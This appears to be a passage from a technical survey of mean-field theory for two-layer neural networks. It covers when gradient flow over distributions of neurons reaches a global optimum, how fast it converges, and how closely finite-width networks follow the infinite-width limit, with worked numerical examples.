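Convexity rules out bad local minima if we can move from one distribution towards any other by mixing, which removes some neurons from one place and makes them appear in another. Gradient descent can't do this, because neurons move continuously. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas. As long as all the mass stays in two separate regions, the share in each cannot change. In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons "do not teleport" and call the inference from convexity in μ to convergence a common source of confusion.

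A one-dimensional example illustrates the difference, using an activation σ that Mei and colleagues designed to make training fail. It equals −2.5 for inputs up to 0, falls linearly to −4 at 0.5, rises linearly to 7.5 at 1.5, and stays there. The training set is one example with x = 1 and y = 10, every output weight is fixed at 1, and each neuron has a single input weight w. The output f is the average of σ(w) over the neurons, and the loss is ½(f − 10)². The best possible output is 7.5, reached when every neuron has w ≥ 1.5.

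If all the neurons start at w = 0, they can reach w = 1.5 in at least two ways. In one, a growing share of them jump directly to 1.5 while the rest stay at 0. In another, they all move together along the line, which is the shortest path in W₂.

| Progress | Loss when a share of neurons jumps | Loss when all neurons travel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 1/3 | 42.0 | 98.0 |
| 2/3 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
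| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The loss F is convex and decreasing along the first path, but along the second it rises before it falls, so it is not convex there. If F were convex along all shortest paths in W₂, gradient flow could stop only at a global minimizer. Peyré notes that losses of this type, with pairwise interactions between neurons, generally lack this property.

### Stationary distributions and optimal distributions

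The loss falls at the rate ∫ |∇J|² dμ_t, so the flow stops when ∇J = 0 wherever μ_t has mass. Mei and colleagues proved that a distribution is stationary exactly when this condition holds. The condition does not constrain J where there are no neurons.

A distribution μ is a global optimum exactly when J(w|μ) takes its lowest value over all w wherever μ has mass. If some mass is where J is higher, moving a little of it to a point where J is lower reduces the loss F. Conversely, because F is convex in μ, F(ν) ≥ F(μ) + ∫ J(w|μ) d(ν − μ)(w) for every ν. If all the mass of μ is at the minimum of J, the integral cannot be negative, so no ν has a lower loss.

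In the example, J(w|μ) = (f − 10)σ(w). Because f is always below 10, J is a negative multiple of the activation. It is flat for w ≤ 0, peaks at w = 0.5, and is flat at a lower value from w = 1.5 onwards. Each neuron ends in the flat region on the side of the peak where it started. The table gives the final J for two starting distributions and for the optimum.

| | All neurons start below 0.5 | Standard normal start | Global optimum |
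|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons on the plateau | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| J on the plateau (w ≤ 0) | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.3 |
| J at the peak (w = 0.5) | 50.0 | 37.7 | 10.0 |
| J on the plain (w ≥ 1.5) | −93.8 | −70.6 | −18.8 |
| Loss | 78.1 | 44.3 | 3.1 |

All three distributions are stationary because J is flat on both the plateau and the plain, but only the last is optimal. The normal initialization places neurons everywhere on the line, yet 69% of them end up on the wrong side of the hill, even in an infinitely wide network. Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons with this activation on 320-dimensional data. SGD reached a low loss from one initialization scale and a high loss from another, and the continuum equation predicted both outcomes.

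The example fails partly because its output weights are fixed. If they are trained too, J(a, u) = a·g(u), where g(u) is the average of r_iσ(u·x_i) over the examples. After the normal start, g equals 23.5 on the plateau, so the neurons there are no longer stationary. Their output weights fall at that rate, pass through zero and become negative. A negative output weight times −2.5 adds a positive amount to the output.

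Since J is linear in a, it has a minimum only if g(u) = 0 for every u, which is the condition for a global optimum. Stationarity requires g(u) = 0 and a∇g(u) = 0 only where there are neurons, so a stationary distribution need not be a global optimum. The silent ReLU neurons of the first section are an example. With x = 1, y = 1 and every neuron inactive, g(u) = −max(u, 0), which is zero at every neuron but negative for u > 0. Gradient flow from a well-spread initial distribution can converge to such a distribution only if it leaves no neurons in the region u > 0, and the theorem of Chizat and Bach rules this out under conditions on the activation and the initial distribution.

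## When the mean-field flow can only stop at a global optimum

Chizat and Bach proved that, under conditions on the activation and the loss, if a mean-field flow starts with neurons in every direction and converges, its limit is a global optimum. The theorem does not guarantee that the flow converges.

### A single training example

Take the example x = 1, y = 1 again, with an infinitely wide ReLU network under 1/m scaling. Each neuron has an output weight a and one input weight u, and the output f is the average of a·max(u, 0) over the neurons. With the square loss ½(f − 1)², the first variation is

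J(a, u) = −(1 − f) · a · max(u, 0).

Every neuron moves downhill on J. For an inactive neuron, one with u < 0, J is flat and the neuron stays where it is. An active neuron moves according to

da/dt = (1 − f)u and du/dt = (1 − f)a.

If every neuron starts with a negative input weight, the loss therefore stays at ½ for ever.

Now suppose that one neuron in a thousand starts with a = u = 1 and the rest are inactive. The output starts at 0.001. The two weights of an active neuron stay equal, so their product grows at the relative rate 2(1 − f). These neurons produce the whole output, so

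df/dt = 2f(1 − f).

This is the logistic equation. Its solution is f(t) = 1/(1 + 999e^(−2t)), which reaches ½ at t = ½ ln 999 ≈ 3.45.

| Time | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

Training seems to have stalled until time 2, when the loss has fallen by only about 10%. By the end, the weights of each active neuron have grown from 1 to about 31.6, because one neuron in a thousand has to produce the whole output. If only one neuron in a million were active at the start, the output would pass ½ at time 6.9. The waiting time depends on the share of active neurons only through its logarithm, so any positive share is enough.

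Neurons can also start with a ≠ u. While f is below 1, the sum a + u of an active neuron grows at a rate proportional to itself and the difference a − u shrinks, so both weights end up positive if the neuron starts with u > 0 and a > −u. If a and u are independent standard normal variables, 3/8 of all neurons meet this condition. A finite network needs only one such neuron, and the chance that ten neurons include none is about 0.9%.

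### The theorem

With more data J has a more complicated shape, but whether it is negative at w still depends only on the direction of w. This is because the function Ψ(w) computed by a ReLU neuron with weights w is positively homogeneous of degree 2, so doubling w multiplies both Ψ(w) and J by four.

Bach and Chizat use this to state a simplified version of the theorem. They write each neuron as w = rη, where r is its length and η is its direction, a point on the unit sphere. The network's output is the average of r²Ψ(η), so all that matters is how much squared length points in each direction. Let ν be the distribution of squared length over the sphere. Its total mass is the average of r² and does not have to be 1. With d input weights and one output weight per neuron, the sphere has dimension d. The premises are as follows:

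- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output.
- Ψ is positively homogeneous of degree 2 and has d continuous derivatives on the sphere.
- The initial distribution ν₀ has finite mass and full support, which here means that every open set of directions has positive mass.

The flow then exists for all time, and if ν_t converges to a limit ν∞, that limit is a global optimum.

The original theorem of Chizat and Bach places a slightly weaker condition on the initialization. The initial neurons must lie in a bounded region, and their support must separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one, so that every continuous path between the spheres crosses it. Neurons spread evenly over a single sphere satisfy this. The theorem also covers training with a penalty on the weights, provided that the penalty has the same degree of homogeneity as Ψ, as the sum of the squared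 weights does.

Chizat and Bach also extend the result to finite networks. If the infinite-width flow converges, its loss is within ε/2 of the minimum at some time t₀. By the finite-time limit theorem of the previous section, every sufficiently wide network has a loss within ε/2 of the infinite network's loss at t₀. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so these networks stay within ε of the minimum from then on. The argument gives no formula for the necessary width, which according to Peyré is unknown even under suitable assumptions on the data.

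### Why the flow cannot settle at a bad limit

In terms of length and direction, the flow becomes

dr/dt = −2rJ(η|ν) and dη/dt = −∇J(η|ν),

where the gradient is taken along the sphere. The squared length r² of a neuron therefore grows at the relative rate −4J. Neurons get longer where J is negative and shorter where it is positive.

A distribution ν is optimal when J takes its lowest value wherever ν has mass. Since J(cw) = c²J(w), J either has minimum zero or is unbounded below. The condition for a global optimum is therefore that J = 0 wherever ν has mass and J ≥ 0 in every direction. Any limit of the flow has J = 0 wherever it has mass, because otherwise the neurons there would still be changing length. The proof that J ≥ 0 in every direction is by contradiction.

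1. Full support persists. At any finite time t, the map from a neuron's initial direction to its current one is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so it cannot empty an open region of the sphere. The growth factor of the squared length is always positive. Every open set of directions therefore still has positive mass at time t.
2. Suppose that J(η|ν∞) is negative in some direction. Choose a level v between that negative value and zero such that the gradient of J is not zero anywhere on the level set J = v. Let K be the set of directions with J(η|ν∞) ≤ v.
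3. Since ν_t converges to ν∞, the function J(·|ν_t) and its gradient are close to their limits after some time t₀. From then on J is below v/2 throughout K, and on the boundary of K its gradient still points outwards. Neurons move against the gradient, so no neuron leaves K.
4. The mass in K grows at least as fast as exp(2|v|(t − t₀)). It was positive at time t₀ by step 1, so it becomes infinite as t grows. But ν_t was supposed to converge to a distribution with finite mass.

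In the single-example network the directions form a circle, and we can compute K. Let α be the angle for which a is proportional to cos α and u to sin α. If no neuron is active, the output is zero and J = −½ sin 2α for α between 0° and 90°. With v = −¼, K is the sector from 15° to 75°. While f is below ½, J stays below −⅛ in this sector, and every neuron in it turns towards 45°. If any neurons start there, their mass grows at least as fast as exp(t/2), so the output must eventually reach ½ and the flow cannot converge to the inactive distribution.

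The proof uses infinite width in step 1. When a finite network stops at a bad stationary point, every neuron is at a point where J is flat, and none remains in K. In the infinite network, for any t₀, a small region of initial directions leads into K at time t₀, and full support guarantees that some neurons start in that region. A finite network escapes in the same way if one of its neurons starts there. The region can shrink as t₀ grows, and the theorem gives no lower bound on its size. Chizat and Bach suggest estimating the size of such sets in particular problems as a guide to the number of neurons needed.

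### What each premise contributes

The most important premise is that the flow converges, which Bach and Chizat cannot show in general. According to Chizat and Bach, such a proof usually requires that the path stay in a compact set, so that no mass drifts off to infinity, and that the loss satisfy a Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat it can be around its stationary points. Neither condition is known to hold for these flows in general. Even a gradient flow that stays in a bounded region can keep moving without converging. Chizat and Bach do not expect this behaviour but could not rule it out under interesting assumptions. Petit and colleagues cite a general principle by Carrillo, Gvalani and Wu under which Wasserstein gradient flows approach the set of stationary distributions, but nobody has yet applied it to neural networks.

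In some problems the flow does not converge. If we replace the square loss with the logistic loss in the single-example network, the output satisfies df/dt = 2f/(1 + e^f), so it grows without bound and the loss tends to zero, its infimum. Training succeeds, but ν_t has no limit, so the theorem does not apply. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) makes the same point about separable data in general and then uses the divergence to determine which classifier the network approaches. The flow can also fail to converge under the square loss, when the target is so complicated that networks can approach the infimum of the loss but not reach it. Any limit would have to be a global optimum, and none exists.

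Full support ensures that K contains some of the mass. Without it, the flow can fail, as the inactive network shows. The flow can also fail if every neuron starts with the same weights. The neurons then all receive the same gradient and stay identical, so the infinitely wide network behaves like a single neuron and has the same local minima. Full support holds at every finite time but can be lost in the limit, where the neurons may gather in a few directions, as they do when a student network recovers its teacher's neurons.

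Homogeneity makes the neurons in K grow. In the example with the activation designed by Mei and colleagues, the normal initialization already placed some neurons where J was lowest. But their output weights were fixed and the activation was capped, so their contribution could not grow and the loss stayed high.

Smoothness makes the flow well defined and its map of directions invertible, and it guarantees that the level v in step 2 exists. If the gradient of J vanished somewhere on the boundary of K, a small change in J could let neurons leave K. By the Morse–Sard theorem, almost every level of a function with d continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional sphere avoids this problem. With fewer derivatives there are counterexamples, but they rely on artificial constructions such as the Cantor set, and Chizat and Bach believe the condition has no practical importance.

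The last step of the argument uses the convexity of the loss. Without convexity, the argument would still show that J is never negative at a limit, so adding a few neurons anywhere could not lower the loss to first order, but a very different distribution might still have a lower loss.

### The kink in ReLU

ReLU is homogeneous but not differentiable at zero, so the theorem above does not cover the activation that motivated it. The kink causes trouble in step 1. In the single-example network, take neurons with a > 0 and u close to zero. Those with u slightly negative never move, while those with u slightly positive turn towards 45°. An empty sector opens between them, so the distribution loses full support at once. The gap is harmless here because the neurons that left it have moved towards the best direction, but a general proof has to rule out harmful gaps.

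If the inputs come from a distribution with a density, averaging over them smooths out most of the kinks. But Chizat and Bach proved that the derivative of a ReLU neuron is still discontinuous where the input weights are all zero and the output weight is not. Near such a point, the direction of the input weight vector determines which half of the inputs the neuron responds to, so the neuron's gradient jumps when that vector passes through zero. The gradient flow is then not well defined, even for a finite network.

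They avoid this problem by fixing the output weights at +1 or −1 and replacing each input weight θ with its signed square, θ|θ|. These networks can represent the same functions as ordinary ReLU networks, but each neuron is now a differentiable function of θ, while still homogeneous of degree 2. The theorem then holds if the initial neurons cover a sphere for both output signs and the Morse–Sard property is also assumed. But gradient descent follows a different path on signed squares than on ordinary weights, so the result does not settle whether training converges to a global optimum with the ordinary weights people use in practice.

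Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks*, studies ordinary ReLU networks trained on the population loss. The paper shows that when the initial neurons point in all directions, the loss reaches the lowest value any predictor could attain if and only if the function the network computes converges in a weak sense. The distribution of neurons need not converge, so the result covers targets that no distribution of neurons fits exactly. It requires a technical condition on the data distribution and again assumes a Morse–Sard property. Bach and Chizat cite this work, together with their own 2020 paper, for the ReLU version of the theorem, and note that both need stronger assumptions on the data and the initialization than the smooth version does.

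### Activations that are not homogeneous

A sigmoid neuron a·σ(u·x) is homogeneous only in its output weight. As before, J(a, u) = a·g(u), where g(u) is the error-weighted average of the activation over the examples. Chizat and Bach proved a second version of their theorem for bounded activations like this one. Setting all output weights to zero and spreading the input weights over the whole space satisfies its condition on the initialization.

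The proof follows the same plan, with two differences. First, neurons in the region where g is negative gain output weight at a steady rate, so their mass grows linearly instead of exponentially. Second, a neuron whose output weight has the wrong sign can't help until that weight passes through zero, and meanwhile its input weights drift away from where it would be useful. Only neurons that start very close to a peak or trough of g stay there long enough, and the full support of the initial distribution guarantees that some neurons start that close.

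This proof also had a gap, which Petit and colleagues repaired. The input weights can now become arbitrarily large, where a sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient of g fades to zero along the boundary of the region. A small change in g could then push neurons out. They add the assumption that changes in the gradient of g fade faster than 1/|u|, uniformly, as the distribution approaches its limit, and show that this holds for the sigmoid and tanh when the inputs have a continuous density that decays fast enough.

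Their main aim was to cover the smooth activations of current networks, such as SiLU, σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Neither is homogeneous. For example, SiLU is 0.73 at z = 1 and 1.76 at z = 2, which is more than double. But for large inputs SiLU is practically a ReLU, since it is 9.9995 at z = 10 and almost exactly 20 at z = 20.

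Petit and colleagues isolate the part of the argument that does not depend on homogeneity. They call a set A of neuron weights an escape region for a distribution μ if A contains an open set and there are η, ε > 0 such that any neuron in A keeps J ≤ −η, even if it leaves A, for as long as the distribution of neurons stays within Wasserstein distance ε of μ.

The contradiction then takes only a few lines. Since J is linear in the output weights a, the flow gives

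d(½|a|²)/dt = −J.

The squared output weight of a neuron from an escape region therefore grows by at least 2η per unit of time. If the share of neurons in A at time t₀ is p, the average of |a|² over all neurons is at least 2ηp(t − t₀). With η = 0.1 and p = one in a million, this lower bound takes five million units of time to reach 1, but it grows without limit. Convergence in the Wasserstein distance requires the average squared weight to stay bounded, so the flow cannot converge to μ. If every non-optimal distribution has an escape region and the initial distribution has full support, any limit must be a global optimum.

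What remains is to find the escape regions. Petit and colleagues give three constructions.

| Type of activation | Examples | Number of outputs | Inputs | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | sigmoid, tanh, softsign | one | continuous density with fast decay | g has a suitable non-zero level without flat points |
| Like a ReLU for large inputs | GELU, SiLU, softplus, ELU | any | density | the large-weight limit of J has such a level |
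| Smooth, at most linear growth | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, softplus | any | a finite training set is allowed | the length of g has a proper peak |

For activations that resemble a ReLU, the region consists of neurons whose input and output weights are large and of comparable size. At that scale, J is almost homogeneous of degree 2, and both sets of weights grow exponentially, as in the original theorem. The argument requires the inputs to have a density, so it applies to the population loss but does not directly cover the training loss on n examples.

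The construction in the last row of the table does cover finite training sets. It also handles several outputs, as in multi-class classification, where a and g(u) are vectors and J is their inner product. With one output, the sign of a fixes which way the input weights move, but with several, a can change direction during training and the input weights may follow it out of the useful region. Petit and colleagues assume that |g(u)|² has a local maximum where it curves downwards in every direction. They place the escape region in a narrow tube around this maximum and require a to point roughly opposite to g(u). Inside the tube, the input weights move back towards the centre while the output weights grow.

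This assumption has to hold for every non-optimal distribution, and there is no general way to check it in advance. The same is true of the assumptions about levels in the other two constructions. Petit and colleagues consider the condition on levels weak, because every non-constant function with enough derivatives satisfies it. They regard bounded activations with several outputs as a major open question, since the tube is much smaller than the escape regions in the other cases.

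The tube also works for attention, which transformer language models use to combine information from different words. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head computes a weighted average of the input vectors, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match, and multiplies the result by a value matrix V. If the layer's output is the average over m heads, each head corresponds to a neuron and its V to the neuron's output weights. Petit and colleagues prove, under the assumption about a peak, that if training a single layer with infinitely many heads converges, it converges to a global optimum.

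The result concerns a simplified layer. In practice, the matching scores come from the product of a key matrix and a query matrix. Petit and colleagues train this product directly as one matrix A, because the gradients with respect to its factors grow too quickly for their assumptions. They also fix the input length and leave out the other parts of a transformer.

The initialization is closer to practice because the theorems allow Gaussian weights, which have full support over the parameter space. Petit and colleagues expect the argument to work with less than full support. All their theorems still assume that the flow converges in the Wasserstein distance.

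### Teacher and student in 100 dimensions

A finite network cannot have full support, and in high dimension it is far from it. For example, the weight vectors of 20 neurons cannot span a 100-dimensional input space. Bach and Chizat tested how many neurons are enough in a teacher-student experiment with d = 100. The teacher was a ReLU network with 10 neurons, and the student minimized the expected square loss by stochastic gradient descent, taking 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005 and 100 examples per step. They did 30 runs for each width m, each with a new teacher and new initial weights, and counted a run as a success if its final loss was below 0.001.

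At small widths some runs ended in local minima, but the success rate quickly approached 1 as m increased beyond the teacher's 10 neurons. The failures at small widths may include slow runs as well as stuck ones, because the criterion does not distinguish them. The teacher also guarantees that a network with few neurons can reach zero loss, which need not be true of real data. Within these limits, the experiment suggests that much less than full support is enough to reach a global optimum.

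Chizat and Bach had earlier compared training all the weights with the convex alternative of training only the output weights and keeping the input weights at their initial values. Their teacher networks had 20 neurons in 100 dimensions and used ReLU in one experiment and sigmoid in another. Training all the weights needed only slightly more neurons than the teacher had. With fixed input weights, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension, because some neuron must start close to each teacher neuron.

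The initial output weights also matter. Chizat and Bach showed this on a signal-processing problem with the same mathematical form, recovering five spikes from a blurred and noisy signal. Each particle's position corresponds to the input weights, and its height to the output weight.

| Initial heights | Particles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | more than 7 | success |
| Half +1, half −1 | 10 | success |
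| All +1 | 15 | failure |
| All +1 | 30 | success |

When all heights start at +1, a particle's height can become negative only if it falls to zero while the particle stays near a peak of g. With 15 particles, none started close enough to a peak for this to happen.

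## How fast the mean-field flow converges, and whether finite networks follow it

Chizat and Bach's theorem does not bound how long the infinite network takes to reach a low loss, and the limit theorem that extends it to finite networks has an error bound that grows exponentially with training time. To prove that a network of moderate width reaches a low loss, we need a convergence rate for the infinite network and a bound on the gap between the finite and infinite networks that is still useful when the loss gets low.

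### A rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, proved a rate for ReLU networks that train both layers on the population square loss. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the labels come from a target network that is also infinitely wide. All output weights are positive. Because a ReLU neuron is homogeneous, such a network is fully described by a density on the sphere of input-weight directions, which measures how much output the neurons pointing in each direction contribute. The theorem has these conditions:

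- The initial density and the target density are both at least some α > 0 in every direction.
- Both densities take the same value at opposite directions.
- The initial density has γ square-integrable derivatives and the target density has γ + 1, with γ at least d/2.
- The initial loss is below a threshold, which depends on d, γ, α and the size of the derivatives.

The dimension d must also be even, a restriction that Chizat and colleagues adopted for convenience. The loss then satisfies

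F(t) ≤ F(0)·(1 + t/C)^(−p), with p = 1 + 2(γ + 1)/d.

The smallest allowed γ gives p = 2 + 2/d, so the loss always falls faster than 1/t². In 100 dimensions, 50 derivatives give p = 2.02, and p = 3 requires 99. The flow provably converges within this neighbourhood of the target, whereas Chizat and Bach had to assume convergence. Earlier local results covered only targets made of a few neurons.

The conditions on the density limit the functions the network can learn. A pair of neurons with opposite directions η and −η computes |η·x|, so the target function must be even. It must also have at least d + 2 square-integrable derivatives, or 102 in 100 dimensions. Because all output weights are positive, the theorem covers such a function only after we add a large enough constant.

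### Why the rate is polynomial and local

The rate depends on smoothness because the flow corrects fine detail slowly. Chizat and colleagues explain this with a simpler model in which the neurons live on a torus and the target density is uniform. We can write the difference between the current density and the target as a sum of waves. With a kernel as smooth as the ReLU one, a wave of frequency k decays at a rate proportional to k^(−d). A wave of frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to decay as a wave of frequency 1 in two dimensions, and 10¹⁰ times as long in ten dimensions.

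By time t, the flow has removed the waves with frequencies up to about t^(1/d). If the density has γ derivatives, a wave of frequency k has a squared amplitude of at most order k^(−2γ) and contributes k^(−d−2) times that to the loss. At k = t^(1/d), the product is t^(−(2γ+d+2)/d), which is the rate in the theorem. Training with the fixed kernel of the lazy regime also fits high frequencies last.

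The lower bound α on the density ensures that there are neurons wherever J has a slope. The loss falls at least at the rate ∫ |∇J|² dμ, and if the density is at least α everywhere, this is at least α times the unweighted integral of |∇J|². Without the bound, the only places where J is steep could be places with no neurons. Most of the proof shows that the density stays positive and smooth throughout training, and that part uses the assumption of a small initial loss.

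Chizat and colleagues suspect that some condition of this kind is necessary, because Safran and Shamir found strict local minima in finite ReLU networks trained on the population loss. Chizat and colleagues also studied an energy that cannot have such minima, in which the neurons repel one another like electric charges and the target acts as a background of opposite charge. By Earnshaw's theorem from electrostatics, point charges have no stable equilibrium in such a field. They proved convergence for this energy from any bounded initial density. The loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2αt) if the initial and target densities are both at least α.

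They also found no sign of bad minima in simulations of ReLU networks. They trained an 800-neuron student on an 800-neuron teacher with two-dimensional inputs, starting from a uniform density. The loss converged in every run, slightly faster than the theorem predicts. But two-dimensional inputs are an easy case, and the theorem gives no explicit value for the threshold on the initial loss.

### Noise and weight decay

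We can obtain a rate from any starting point by changing the algorithm. Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds random noise and weight decay to the motion of each neuron:

dw_j = −∇J(w_j|μ) dt − λw_j dt + √(2τ) dW_j.

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, τ is the strength of the noise, and the W_j are independent Brownian motions. In the infinite-width limit, this is the Wasserstein gradient flow of a different objective,

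G(μ) = F(μ) + (λ/2) ∫ |w|² dμ + τ ∫ μ log μ dw.

The last term is the negative entropy, which is lower the more the neurons spread out. It is strictly convex in μ, and F is convex, so G has only one minimizer. A stationary distribution must satisfy

J(w|μ) + λ|w|²/2 + τ log μ(w) = constant.

Noise spreads neurons over the whole parameter space, so this equation holds everywhere, unlike the stationarity condition without noise. It is therefore the condition for a global minimum of G. Solving it for μ gives a density proportional to exp(−[J(w|μ) + λ|w|²/2]/τ).

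Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved in 2018 that the noisy flow converges to this minimizer, but gave no rate. Hu, Ren and colleagues introduced the name mean-field Langevin dynamics in 2019 and proved exponential convergence for strong regularization. In 2022, Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, and independently Chizat, obtained an exponential rate from a log-Sobolev inequality.

Their argument compares the current distribution μ with the density π proportional to exp(−[J(w|μ) + λ|w|²/2]/τ), which is where the neurons would settle if J stopped changing. The objective falls at the rate τ² ∫ |∇log(μ/π)|² dμ. A log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ bounds this integral from below:

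∫ |∇log(μ/π)|² dμ ≥ 2ρ ∫ log(μ/π) dμ.

F is convex, so the gap between G(μ) and its minimum is at most τ ∫ log(μ/π) dμ. Together these facts show that the gap shrinks at a relative rate of at least 2ρτ, so it falls at least as fast as exp(−2ρτt).

The weakness is the constant ρ. If J were zero, π would be a Gaussian with variance τ/λ, and ρ would be λ/τ. If J varies by at most B over the parameter space, a standard perturbation bound gives ρ ≥ (λ/τ) exp(−B/τ), so the guaranteed rate is 2λ exp(−B/τ). With B = 1, this rate is about 8,000 times slower at τ = 0.1 than at τ = 1, and another 22,000 times slower at τ = 0.05.

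This slowdown can be real. In the earlier example with the activation that Mei and colleagues designed, neurons on the plateau had to cross a hill in J of height 18.75. A noisy neuron takes a time roughly proportional to exp(height/τ) to cross it, and that factor is about 43 at τ = 5 and about 1.4 × 10⁸ at τ = 1.

Strong noise speeds up convergence but moves the minimizer of G further from that of the loss F. Chizat showed that if the noise level τ decreases slowly enough, like 1/log t, the flow converges to the minimum value of the original objective. At that rate, however, τ falls to 0.05 only at t ≈ 5 × 10⁸. The noisy deep networks of Tsipory and colleagues avoid this slowdown, but their proof relies on the initial kernel rather than on mean-field scaling.

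Noise also helps a finite network follow its limit, because it gradually damps errors that could otherwise persist and grow. Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved that if a log-Sobolev inequality holds uniformly along the flow, the gap between a network of m neurons and its limit stays of order 1/m at all times.

### How errors grow in a finite network

Suppose m neurons start at random positions, and each has a reference copy that starts at the same point. The neurons move downhill on the function J of their own finite network, while the copies follow the J of the infinite network. The copies do not influence one another, so they remain independent draws from μ_t. The squared difference between their average output and the infinite network's output is therefore of order 1/m.

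It remains to bound Q, the mean squared distance between the actual neurons and their copies, which is zero at the start. The velocities of a neuron and its copy differ for two reasons. The finite network's J is an average over a sample of neurons, which causes a difference of order 1/√m. The neurons have also drifted away from their copies, and if the gradient of J changes at a bounded rate, the resulting difference is at most proportional to the distance. Squaring and collecting terms gives

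dQ/dt ≤ LQ + C/m,

for some constants L and C, and therefore

Q(t) ≤ (C/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)/m.

Grönwall's inequality then bounds the squared output error by a term of order e^(Lt)/m. With L = C = 1 and a million neurons, the bound is about 0.0001 at t = 5, 0.02 at t = 10 and 1.2 at t = 14, which is too large to be useful for a target of order 1. Doubling the time for which the bound is useful requires squaring the width.

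The inequality applies the worst possible growth rate at every moment. In the single-example network of the previous section, one neuron in a thousand starts active and the output obeys df/dt = 2f(1 − f). A network of a million neurons starts with 1,000 active ones, give or take 32, so its initial output is typically off by about 3%. Differentiating the logistic solution with respect to its starting value shows how a small initial error evolves.

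| Time | Output | Error as a multiple of the initial error | Grönwall factor e^(2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 49 | 55 |
| 3.45 | 0.5 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 42 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

The exponential bound is nearly exact while the output is small, because errors then grow as fast as the output. The error peaks at about 0.008, then shrinks as the finite network catches up. A better general bound has to account for when errors grow and when they decay.

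### Targets that take a long time to learn

On some targets, the network makes almost no progress for a long time early in training. The standard example is a single-index target, f(x) = σ(w*·x), which depends on the input only through its component along one unknown direction w*. The difficulty depends on the information exponent k, the lowest degree in the expansion of σ in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. For σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the fourth Hermite polynomial, k is 4.

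Let α be the absolute inner product between a neuron of length 1 and w*. In d dimensions, a random neuron starts with α of about 1/√d. While α is small, it grows approximately according to

dα/dt = α^(k−1).

The solution for α reaches order 1 at a time of about α₀^(−(k−2))/(k − 2), where α₀ is its starting value, so learning takes time of order d^((k−2)/2). With k = 4 and d = 100, α starts at about 0.1 and the neuron needs about 50 units of time. The Grönwall factor with L = 1 is then e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

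Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, proved that polynomially many neurons are enough for such targets. They wrote an equation for the displacement Δ_i of neuron i from its reference copy:

dΔ_i/dt = D_iΔ_i − (the average over j of H_ijΔ_j) + a sampling error of order 1/√m + terms of second order in the displacements.

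The matrix D_i is the negative of the second derivative of J at neuron i. Where J curves downwards, a neuron and its copy move apart. The matrix H describes how the displacement of one neuron changes the forces on the others. It is a matrix of inner products, like the tangent kernel, and the two have the same non-zero eigenvalues when only the input weights are trained. On its own, H can only reduce the mean squared displacement.

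For a single-index target with small α, D_i makes a displacement grow at a relative rate of at most about (k − 1)α^(k−2), which is k − 1 times the relative growth rate of α. Over the whole escape, the displacement therefore grows by a factor of at most about (1/α₀)^(k−1). In the example this is 1,000, or a million for the squared displacement, instead of 5 × 10²¹. Near the start, where a neuron moves slowly, the curvature that amplifies its error is also weak.

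The matrix H complicates the argument because neurons escape at different times. An early neuron could amplify its error a thousandfold and pass it through H to a later neuron, which would amplify it again. A long chain of these transfers could produce exponential growth even though each neuron amplifies its error only once. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by bounding the average influence of one neuron on the others by a quantity of order one over the training time. In the single-index problem, the neurons that have not yet aligned with w* point in many different directions, so they have little influence on one another.

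The general theorem also requires J to curve upwards around each teacher neuron, which brings nearby neurons back towards it. This is possible only if the teacher consists of separate neurons rather than a continuous distribution of them. The theorem also needs a symmetry condition on the teacher, though Glasgow and colleagues do not expect this condition to be essential.

The single-index theorem applies to Gaussian inputs, neurons of length 1 and fixed output weights. The activation must equal the target function σ, and σ must be an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and information exponent at least 4. If the width is at least d^(13k) and the number of examples is at least d^(11k), the finite network stays close to the infinite one until the infinite one has learned the target to a fixed accuracy.

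These are the first polynomial bounds of this kind, but they are extremely large. With k = 4 and d = 32, d^(13k) is about 2 × 10⁷⁸. If L = 1 and the learning time is exactly d, the Grönwall width is e^d, and d⁵² is smaller than e^d only when d is above about 300.

The simulations gave a very different picture of the widths networks need. Glasgow and colleagues trained each network alongside a much wider one containing the same initial neurons. They used 32-dimensional inputs and three targets. One satisfied the theorem's conditions, one was a single-index target that did not match the activation, and one was the product of four ±1 coordinates. As the width m increased from its smallest value of 4,096 neurons, the squared difference in output shrank at least as fast as 1/m. It also shrank almost steadily during training, although the average distance between paired neurons grew roughly in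 proportion to time.

They looked for a target for which finite networks would fail to follow the limit and found none. But they did not vary the input dimension d widely, so the experiments do not show how the required width grows with d.

### When the infinite network is misleading

The condition that neurons keep length 1 matters. Glasgow and colleagues sketch a case in which a network with a homogeneous activation and weights free to grow does not follow its limit. An infinite network contains a small share of neurons that start unusually close to the target direction, and, as in the earlier single-example network, even a minute share can grow until it produces the whole output.

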